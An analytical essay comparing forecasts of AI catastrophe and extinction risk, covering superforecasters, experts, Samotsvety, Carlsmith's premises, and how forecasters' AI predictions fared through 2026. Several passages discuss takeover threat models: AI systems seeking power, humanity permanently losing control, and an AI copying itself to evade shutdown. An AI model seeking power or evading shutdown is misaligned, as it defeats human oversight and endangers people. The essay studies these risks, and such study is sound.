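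The median is a good measure of what a typical forecaster believes. It also limits the effect of careless answers. Some participants remember teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But the median gives no extra weight to a minority who are very worried for good reasons. In Good Judgment's review, five of the 21 reviewers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, and the median would have been the same if all five had said 90%.

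The mean does reflect the chance that this minority is right. A reader who uses the median in effect assumes that the most worried superforecasters are wrong, and should have a reason for this besides their being outnumbered.

The superforecasters' median doesn't depend much on which of them happened to take part. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the median's 95% confidence interval is only about twice the lower end. But that interval only covers the variation expected from picking different, similar people, and all of them might be far from the truth.

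### Forecasters with higher numbers

Selecting different forecasters can change the median much more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares XPT participants by how well they predicted other people's answers. The best fifth of superforecasters gave a median 0.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the worst fifth gave 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The worst fifth of superforecasters therefore had a higher median than the experts as a whole, who gave 6%.

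The best-known rival estimate comes from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record in contests. Thirteen of its forecasters gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Their estimate assumes no other catastrophe happens before the highly capable AI described in Carlsmith's first premise arrives.

That condition makes little difference. Even if Samotsvety had thought an earlier catastrophe was 10% likely, its overall chance of a takeover would be at least 22.5%. The difference in outcome matters more, because a takeover doesn't have to kill anyone. Good Judgment's estimates of 1% for Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070 and 6% for the broader question about 2200 are therefore a fairer comparison than the XPT's 0.38%. Samotsvety's 25% is still at least four times as high as either, even though the 6% has a deadline a century later.

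Samotsvety's record is too good for poor forecasting in general to explain the difference. In *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Scott Alexander describes a contest where about 3,300 people forecast fifty events in 2023. Samotsvety scored in the 98th percentile, while the median of the 56 superforecasters who entered was in the 70th.

This comparison makes Samotsvety look far better than the superforecasters because it sets a team's joint forecast against individuals' forecasts, and groups usually beat their members. The XPT's 0.38% is also a group's number. When Alexander averaged the superforecasters' answers, the result scored above the 95th percentile, only a little below Samotsvety. One Samotsvety member had done most of the team's work and shown it to the others, and Alexander had to trust that they had made the forecasts in January. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts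 and gives more weight to forecasters with better records, scored higher than all of them, at the 99.5th percentile.

The contest shows that forecasters as good as the superforecasters can reach a much higher estimate of AI risk. That estimate isn't necessarily right, since Samotsvety has no track record on questions about 2100 either. The XPT had nearly seven times as many superforecasters as Samotsvety had members, but Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI and spent longer on it.

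Several members of FRI's concerned group also had strong forecasting records, but FRI had picked them because they were worried. Surveys of people who work on AI safety have a similar problem, because few people who think the danger from AI is negligible choose to spend their careers on it. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median 30% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable because AI systems failed to do what people intended.

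More recent figures suggest that the typical superforecaster's estimate has hardly changed. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%. In FRI's survey of May and June 2026, which Liam Robins used for his second calculation, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by the same year at 0.88%. The figure rose by only a fifth during four years of rapid progress in AI. The low estimates therefore didn't just reflect the mood in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

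### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Some critics would ignore all these estimates, high or low. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that putting a number on speculation only makes it look like evidence. They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. But they point out that governments have to choose which dangers to prepare for, and already give little attention to some, such as an alien invasion.

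Narayanan and Kapoor follow their own advice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe what they consider the median outcome for AI and, instead of trying to give probabilities, make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy.

The difficulty of checking small probabilities supports their view. Suppose one forecaster says 0.38% for each of a hundred unrelated disasters and another says 3%. If the second forecaster is right, the chance that none of the disasters happens is

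0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

A hundred questions without a disaster would be fairly good evidence against the forecaster who said 3%. But extinction from AI by 2100 is only one question. If humanity survives, the odds that the lower forecaster was right rise by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, so even in 2100 the survivors would have almost no idea which forecaster had been better calibrated.

Some of the skeptics in FRI's project were just as doubtful about their own numbers. Gus said he agreed with Tetlock's original view that "long-term forecasts of this nature are very unreliable". But Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others which found that, on some types of questions, experts looking 25 years ahead were more accurate than a simple extrapolation from base rates. The experts were much less accurate at 25 years than at two years or less, and nobody knows how much further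 their accuracy would fall over 78 years.

Karger tells people who would discard the numbers that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. In congressional hearings and workshops on AI, people assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large. Published estimates let them say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. He compares such estimates to the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track expectations about growth and unemployment. But he concedes that an official can't do much with an unexplained number from strangers on the internet, and he recommends that anyone who uses the XPT's estimates in a model add uncertainty to them.

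This is a good defence of asking people for numbers, but it doesn't show that any of those numbers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that officials should state their assumptions and still deny that they should base a budget on the 0.38% forecast.

The exact number may also matter less for policy than either side suggests. One skeptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Karger suspects that many people whose risk estimates differ tenfold would support the same common-sense policies.

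A private person deciding what to believe can't avoid the problem this way. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is too unreliable to guide a government, your own estimate of 25% is open to the same objection, because it is the same kind of probability. The objection is therefore no reason to keep your 25% instead of averaging the two log-odds with equal weight, which would lower it to 3.4%.

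## Does it matter that many forecasters had no detailed model of AI?

People whose forecasts are as far apart as 0.38% and 25% may also have known very different amounts about AI. Many worried researchers derive their probability from a domain model, a detailed account of how AI systems will develop and how they could cause harm. A forecaster can also estimate a probability without such a model, for example by asking how often similar fears have come true. If most of the XPT's superforecasters did this because they knew little about AI, that could be a good reason to give their median less weight.

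### What participants remember

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, recalls that many of the others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He admits he was unprepared, because he had almost forgotten that smart people could hold this view. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. That person began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation.

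McCluskey was also unimpressed by the experts' knowledge. He guessed that they would do better than chance, but maybe not by much, and that many changes of mind in the tournament may have been "the blind leading the blind". He also blamed the format, which spread the debate over 59 questions and nearly three months. In his view, it produced little after the first couple of weeks. He would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

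Another participant, Damien Laird, noticed that people wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. He doubts he has ever had a conversation in a comment thread where both sides learned something and changed their minds, and he kept wanting to set up calls instead.

Readers of Scott Alexander's post on the tournament described their own experiences of it. One participant thought only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another estimated perhaps 20% after the first round, with only two or three people answering many of the questions. One forecaster held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another, asked how many people would ever live in the future, gave a number below 100. A software engineer who had found the tournament through Alexander's blog concluded, to their surprise, that the organisers must have counted them as an expert.

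These are memories of particular teams, and other participants had better experiences. One remembers that several teammates wrote detailed, well-supported explanations and that the team discussed AI a lot without changing anyone's mind. Another found the best discussions came late. One member of the superforecaster group had a PhD in machine learning and still thought extinction very unlikely. Another participant made the opposite complaint to McCluskey's, saying that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

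Karger read the discussions as they happened. He told Rodriguez and Harris that some were very good and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He couldn't say how common each kind was. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions, give the debates more structure and recruit experts more systematically.

In FRI's survey, 44% of the experts had worked directly on existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. But that work could have been on nuclear weapons or pandemics, so the hours are a poor measure of knowledge about AI.

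Carelessness explains the low numbers less well than ignorance does. The superforecasters who were worst at predicting other people's answers gave much higher estimates of extinction risk than those who were best at it. If predicting others' answers badly is a sign of low effort, removing the least careful superforecasters would have made the group's estimate even lower.

### Would more study have changed their minds?

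FRI answers the complaint that forecasters knew too little about AI by pointing to its adversarial collaboration, where the skeptics hardly changed their forecasts after a median of 80 hours' work. These skeptics had stood out for their good reasoning in the XPT, so they weren't the people whose answers had dismayed their teammates. Karger points out that critics can always say participants should have thought for longer, but he sees no evidence that the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

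The man whom McCluskey had told about Pearl took part in this project too, and he remained a skeptic. Afterwards he listed twelve things that he thought would probably have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity. They included the invention of artificial general intelligence, cheap and capable robots, infrastructure for AI wherever people live, governments giving up power, and a failure to notice the danger in time. He suggested that the two camps differ roughly as if one gave each step a 90% chance and the other gave it 70%:

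0.9¹² ≈ 28%

0.7¹² ≈ 1.4%

If he is right, no single fact about AI would settle the disagreement, because a modest difference at each of twelve steps is enough to produce a twentyfold gap. But the calculation depends on all twelve steps being necessary. Someone with a different model of AI might say that a capable enough AI could build its own robots and wouldn't need governments to hand over anything. If so, several steps should be dropped, and estimating the others carefully wouldn't correct the error of leaving them in.

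Eighty hours of reading and debate also didn't make the skeptics AI specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues note that those without a technical background were open about this. When FRI asked about the future price of computing power, Blake wrote that he was "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". Eve relied on crude estimates of current trends. The skeptics had learned the arguments about AI risk but couldn't necessarily check the technical claims in them.

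The stronger objection is that FRI had picked these people for their low estimates. In an online discussion of the results, a superforecaster from the XPT argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to move smart people with good forecasting records. A critic replied that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters is very different from failing to convince ones selected for disagreeing with you. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group then pointed out that the skeptics could have started low and risen by a few points as they found holes in their early thinking. He thought it was still informative that they hadn't.

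Both replies are right. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a sound case for high risk would have had a 30% chance of pushing the skeptics' median above 1%, and an unsound case a 10% chance. Their failure to move would then be about 1.3 times as likely (0.9/0.7) if the case is unsound as if it is sound. For randomly chosen superforecasters, the chances might have been 70% and 20%, which would make the same failure about 2.7 times as likely (0.8/0.3). Selecting skeptics greatly weakens the evidence against the case for high risk but doesn't eliminate it.

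The superforecaster also argued that the two studies support each other. The XPT's superforecasters were a much more typical group but debated in poor conditions, while the skeptics in the later project had good conditions but unusually low estimates. Neither group raised its estimates, so he thought that typical superforecasters probably wouldn't have raised theirs in good conditions either. That is plausible, but Good Judgment's panel is a partial counterexample. Its median forecast for Carlsmith's catastrophe more than tripled during the review, though news about AI may have caused the rise.

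### Why a generalist might still do better

Tetlock's early research made many people doubt specialists' forecasts. He found that experts were overconfident and that expertise improved their predictions less than the experts expected. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he denies that this makes specialists useless. He says they know less than they think about some kinds of question, and struggle on others to beat a simple rule such as extending the current trend. It isn't obvious whether extinction from AI belongs in either category.

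The evidence that superforecasters beat specialists is also less clear than its reputation suggests. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of that evidence, describes mixed expectations, since common sense favours experts but also somewhat favours skilled forecasters, and Tetlock's work counts mainly against experts on politics.

As Scott Alexander understood the evidence, the average forecaster did worse than the average American intelligence analyst, despite the popular story that superforecasters beat the analysts. On his reading, Tetlock's side won because it combined its forecasts more cleverly. One of its methods gave more weight to people with better records and more expertise, then pushed the combined forecast further from 50%. The XPT's 0.38% is a plain median, so it doesn't have that advantage.

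A better reason to listen to generalists is that specialists in AI risk may be prone to overestimate it. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and afterwards their income and reputation may depend on the danger being real. As the XPT superforecaster pointed out, people who work on AI safety may be among the most important in history if they are right, which gives them a motive to believe it. Familiarity may also make a danger seem larger. One of Alexander's readers knew a researcher on food-borne illness who threw away everything in the fridge if its temperature briefly rose above 4°C, though the researcher may also have known something about bacteria that other people don't.

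Similar pressures can also push estimates down. Anyone who came to believe in a 25% chance of extinction might feel obliged to change career or give up other plans, and one reader thought most people resist the conclusion for this reason. Superforecasters may also have earned their title partly by being slow to predict sudden change, which is rare. That habit helps on most questions but leads to errors when sudden change does happen.

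So selection could partly explain the views of both the worried researchers and the superforecasters. That is a reason not to treat either group's median as what a neutral person would conclude after studying the subject, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

Generalists also have a reason to distrust the kind of argument specialists make. Stella, a member of the concerned group, summarised the skeptics' view as being that arguments with many steps and vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong. The XPT superforecaster compares these arguments to those in academic philosophy, many of which have plausible premises and convince their authors but never produce agreement. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity", working through disaster scenarios with people who already shared their theories.

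This objection works less well against the short version of the case, which is that if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents could end up in charge. The same superforecaster finds this version more persuasive. He sees it as a rough base-rate argument from the history of colonialism and empire, though a weak one, because people get to design the new agents.

Part of the subject is also closer to what superforecasters usually study. If an AI tried to take over, the outcome would depend on how armies, governments and ordinary people responded. A specialist in training language models has no special knowledge of these, and may know less about weapons and wars than someone who has spent years forecasting them.

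If Carlsmith is right that good forecasters' biggest advantage is in weighing considerations, a superforecaster could write a clumsy paragraph about machine learning and still give a good probability. But then readers can't judge the forecaster's skill from that paragraph and have to rely on the track record.

### What a track record doesn't test

Besides being short-range, the superforecasters' record is weak evidence of how well they judge very small probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of the original government tournament chose questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Forecasters could therefore become superforecasters without showing that they could tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk.

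The scoring would hardly have detected the difference anyway. Under the squared-error rule, someone who says *p* when the true chance is *q* can expect an extra penalty of (*p* − *q*)². For a forecaster who says 0.38% when the truth is 3%, that is

(0.0038 − 0.03)² ≈ 0.0007

Forecasting 47.4% for a fair coin has the same expected penalty. A forecaster could underestimate every rare event by a factor of eight and still have an excellent score. Someone who managed a superforecaster in Tetlock's project recalled that the forecaster often gave a 0% chance to things that could realistically happen.

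Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is also hard to choose for AI. One of the tournament's questions was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. A forecaster could look up how many recent years had such an incident and adjust from there. To do the same for AI, they need a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to count, and people disagree about what AI is similar to.

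Suppose you choose new technologies that frightened people, and find 50 of them, none of which caused human extinction. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* cases as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no extinctions in 50 cases, this rule gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. You would need about 260 technologies with no extinction to get down to 0.38%. The rule is crude, and its estimate is probably too high here because it starts by assuming that every possible rate of extinction is equally likely. But the starting point could be far higher if you instead use encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one as the comparison, since the weaker side has often done badly. Wesley, one of the concerned participants, said that different reference classes should at least make people doubt very confident starting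 points.

Choosing between these reference classes requires some idea of what advanced AI will be like. Past technologies are a good guide if it will be a tool like earlier machines, but a poor one if it will make its own plans and compete for resources. A forecaster who starts from a base rate has therefore already assumed part of a model of AI, perhaps without noticing.

Karger gives a related reason to prefer specialists. Superforecasters have been accurate in ordinary times, but if AI is changing very fast, only people at the front of the field may understand what is happening. Geopolitics is also easier for an outsider to learn than AI, since most people have followed it in the news all their lives.

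Still, knowing a field well doesn't guarantee a good model of what it will produce. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, dismissed getting useful power from it as "moonshine". Other scientists discovered nuclear fission five years later. Specialists also had no clear advantage in the XPT's early results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, although the institute adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more.

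### Which parts of the argument need technical knowledge?

The XPT superforecaster made an exception to his claim that failing to persuade forecasters is a bad sign. He thought it was a weaker sign if the argument depends on technical knowledge that they lack. Carlsmith's six premises make it possible to see where that exception applies, because some of them are about machines and others are mostly about people:

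| Premise | Knowledge it mostly needs | Superforecasters' answer compared with Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable, planning AI is possible and affordable | Technical | Higher |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | Business and government | Higher |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | Technical | Higher |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | Both technical and institutional | Lower |
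| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Institutions and human resilience, but also the AI's abilities | Much lower |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | Values | Lower |

On the two most technical premises, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. Replacing their answers on those two with his lowers the product of their six medians from about 0.21% to 0.12%. So their low number didn't come from doubting that the technology would work or from assuming that it would be easy to make safe.

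The fourth and fifth premises matter far more. If you use Carlsmith's answers for those two and keep the superforecasters' for the rest, the product rises to 4.3%. The fourth premise depends partly on the technical question of how systems behave once they leave the laboratory, but also on how carefully companies test them, how quickly someone notices a problem and whether anyone has the authority to switch them off.

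The fifth seems best suited to a generalist, because much of it is about whether governments would act after a trillion dollars of damage and whether people could recover control. The superforecaster with the machine-learning PhD gave mostly non-technical reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. He pointed out that personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and that people still approve the targets of military drones. An AI that killed everyone would also need a way to keep its power stations running without human workers, and several competing AIs might not cooperate.

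But each of these reasons also depends on what the AI can do. An AI's need for power stations protects people only as long as machines can't maintain them, and slow adoption matters less if an AI can act without waiting for anyone to adopt it. McCluskey guessed that about half of the XPT's disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from different expectations about how powerful it would become. A forecaster who understands governments well can still give the fifth premise too low a probability by imagining an AI only slightly better than today's. An AI researcher can give it too high a probability by thinking in detail about the AI but very little about the rest of the world.

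People who both know about AI and can forecast are best placed to judge the fourth and fifth premises. On Good Judgment's panel, three of the ten reviewers with AI expertise put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, compared with two of the other eleven. This is very weak evidence that expertise affects the estimates, because if the five high estimates were scattered at random among the 21 reviewers, at least three would fall among the experts about 45% of the time.

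The highest and lowest estimates among the experts also differed by a factor of at least 50,000. Ten people are too few to show how knowledge of AI affects forecasters in general, but it didn't lead this group to the same answer.

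## How well have the forecasters predicted AI since 2022?

Nobody can score the XPT's forecasts about 2100 yet, but its participants also forecast nearer events. By mid-2025, FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI, green technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters were further off.

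### The first 38 questions

The clearest misses were on four tests of AI ability. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

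| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise of this size wouldn't mean much, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but four are harder to excuse. If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities together would make the whole set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the results all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. On a typical single question, the experts' probability was about three times the superforecasters'. The results surprised the experts too, but their AI forecasts were clearly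 better, by a factor somewhere between three and 65.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on hydrogen, where it was slow. The AI results alone may therefore exaggerate how much better specialists are at forecasting.

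Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public, whom FRI also tested, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. That would put a typical member of this group at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules do well on those. Taking the median of the forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even so, FRI found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

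These results support relying on the group's forecast over any one member's, which is how most people use the 0.38%. They give less reason to trust the group's forecasts of unusual change. A forecaster who expects little to change will score well on most questions but badly on the few where a lot changes.

FRI also checked whether the participants who forecast these events best had different views about the long run. It divided them into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so you can't defend either the low or the high estimates by saying that the most accurate people held them. But the accuracy score combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so we can't use it to tell whether the people who foresaw fast AI progress were more worried about AI.

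### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The XPT ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants, unlike later forecasters, could not take ChatGPT into account. In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

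Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and several others with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so this conclusion suits him, but he includes his own misses:

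| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
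| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters made the same mistake even when the deadline was only months away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, when the best published result on those software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

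Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends in case the faster pace didn't last. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may therefore expect 6% next, rather than 8%.

His verdict is too harsh for some shorter-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey about the end of 2025. The median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. A constant error in the assumed growth rate makes a forecast only slightly wrong over a few months but much more wrong over several years, which may be why the XPT's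 participants did worse.

Forecasts about the economy have also held up better than forecasts about AI itself. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. They expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. So forecasters may understand how slowly institutions change even when they misjudge the technology. Many skeptics base their low estimates of the risk on that kind of knowledge.

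People who forecast from a detailed model of AI have also made mistakes, often in the opposite direction. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later raised to about 75%. At that speed, a year's worth of predicted progress takes 16 months. This is a much smaller error than forecasting 32% on FrontierMath when the actual score was 94%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

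But expertise in AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The best recent forecasts came from a few people who extended fast trends and believed the result, and they would have been hard to identify beforehand.

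### Have superforecasters become more worried?

Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI. FRI asked LEAP's members twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

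Superforecasters no longer expect powerful AI later than experts do. In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI 14 years later than the median expert did. In the spring 2026 survey, both groups gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The definitions and the participants, particularly the experts, changed between the two surveys.

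Their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 rose only from 0.73% in the XPT to 0.88% in LEAP's survey of May and June 2026. Because 2050 is now closer, the rise is a little larger than it looks. Spread evenly over the years remaining, the risk went from about 0.026% a year to 0.036%, an increase of nearly two fifths. That is still a small change given how much sooner they now expect AI to advance.

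The experts' figures went down:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | XPT's AI experts, 2022 | LEAP's experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% |

The experts' median forecast for 2050 was nearly seven times the superforecasters' in 2022 and is now a little over twice as high, though neither group has persuaded the other. The XPT recruited specialists willing to spend months on threats to humanity, while LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers who don't specialise in AI risk. The comparison mostly shows how much the "expert view" depends on whom you invite, so it isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried.

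The superforecasters do expect AI to cause serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, their median forecast was a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%. Most forecasters who explained their answers were thinking of cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

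The median superforecaster considers a major AI disaster about 80 times as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity. Good Judgment's panel had responded to Carlsmith's premises in much the same way. Some LEAP members explained the difference by saying they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a large one could happen.

### Which cruxes have come true?

The 2023 adversarial collaboration is a more direct test, because its participants said in advance which events would change their minds. Several of those events have now happened or nearly happened.

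One question was whether AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem by 2030. The skeptics, who were less worried about AI, gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 10%. AI has since solved more than one such problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, in November 2026. Both groups' forecasts were too low, but the skeptics' was closer.

The skeptics had also said that AI solving such a problem would barely change their estimate of the risk. The median skeptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.10% and expected to raise that to 0.12% if it happened. So small a change fits the rest of their reasoning, though it may look stubborn. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux for both groups. A proof in number theory doesn't involve either of the skeptics' strongest cruxes, which were about lethal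 technologies and about AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways.

You could still think they should have planned to change their forecasts more. An AI that can settle questions mathematicians couldn't answer for more than a century might also find plans and weapons that nobody has thought of, which was one of the worried side's arguments in the XPT. This progress greatly weakens the case of a skeptic who said in 2022 that current methods would need another breakthrough, but it barely affects the case of one who always expected brilliant AI and doubted only that it would try to kill people or succeed.

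AI systems may now match superforecasters at forecasting itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* had placed bots above the public but below the best human forecasters.

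In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political and social questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close to human performance. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander considered AI equal to or better than top humans on ordinary questions.

FRI's summary of an early 2026 LEAP survey made superforecasters sound bullish about AI overtaking them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report was much more nuanced. Good Judgment's business depends on human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but checking the summary against the full report is still worthwhile.

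Anyone who defers to superforecasters because of their good record on short-range questions has the same reason to defer to AI systems, which also have a good record but give higher estimates of AI risk. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the risk forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute now publishes from four leading models. In September 2026, the models' median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is nearly seven times the superforecasters' 0.88%.

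There are good reasons not to simply adopt the four models' forecasts in place of the superforecasters'. The four are general-purpose models, whereas the system that led FRI's benchmark in July combines several models with its own search process. Their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. They were also trained on text written by people, probably including the XPT's results, and their 12.3% for 2100 is suspiciously close to the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave, so they may be repeating that estimate rather than reaching it independently. Still, they are another example of forecasters that are very good at ordinary questions but don't arrive at the superforecasters' estimate.

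As far as is publicly known, neither METR nor a similar evaluator has found that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. Such a finding is the crux with the best chance of bringing the two sides together, and its deadline is still about three years away. METR's results on long software tasks are impressive, but they measure a different ability. The median skeptic expected the finding to raise their risk estimate tenfold, so it would test their position far more seriously than the mathematics did.

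Faster economic growth hasn't arrived either, but the median member of each group had said it wouldn't change their estimate.

### What do the misses say about the risk?

The forecasters were badly wrong about AI's progress, which could mean that they don't understand AI and that their low estimate of its danger deserves little weight. But predicting how clever AI will become and predicting whether it will kill people could be separate skills, in which case failure at one tells you little about the other.

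The case against the forecasters is strongest where their low risk estimates depended on slow progress. XPT participants with low estimates had argued that current methods might stall and that AI enthusiasts were usually wrong. Progress since then has weakened both arguments. Liam Robins gave the superforecasters less weight in 2026 partly because of these errors, which seems reasonable. If forecasters generally expect little change, that habit could lower their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe as well as their forecasts for AI at the Mathematical Olympiad.

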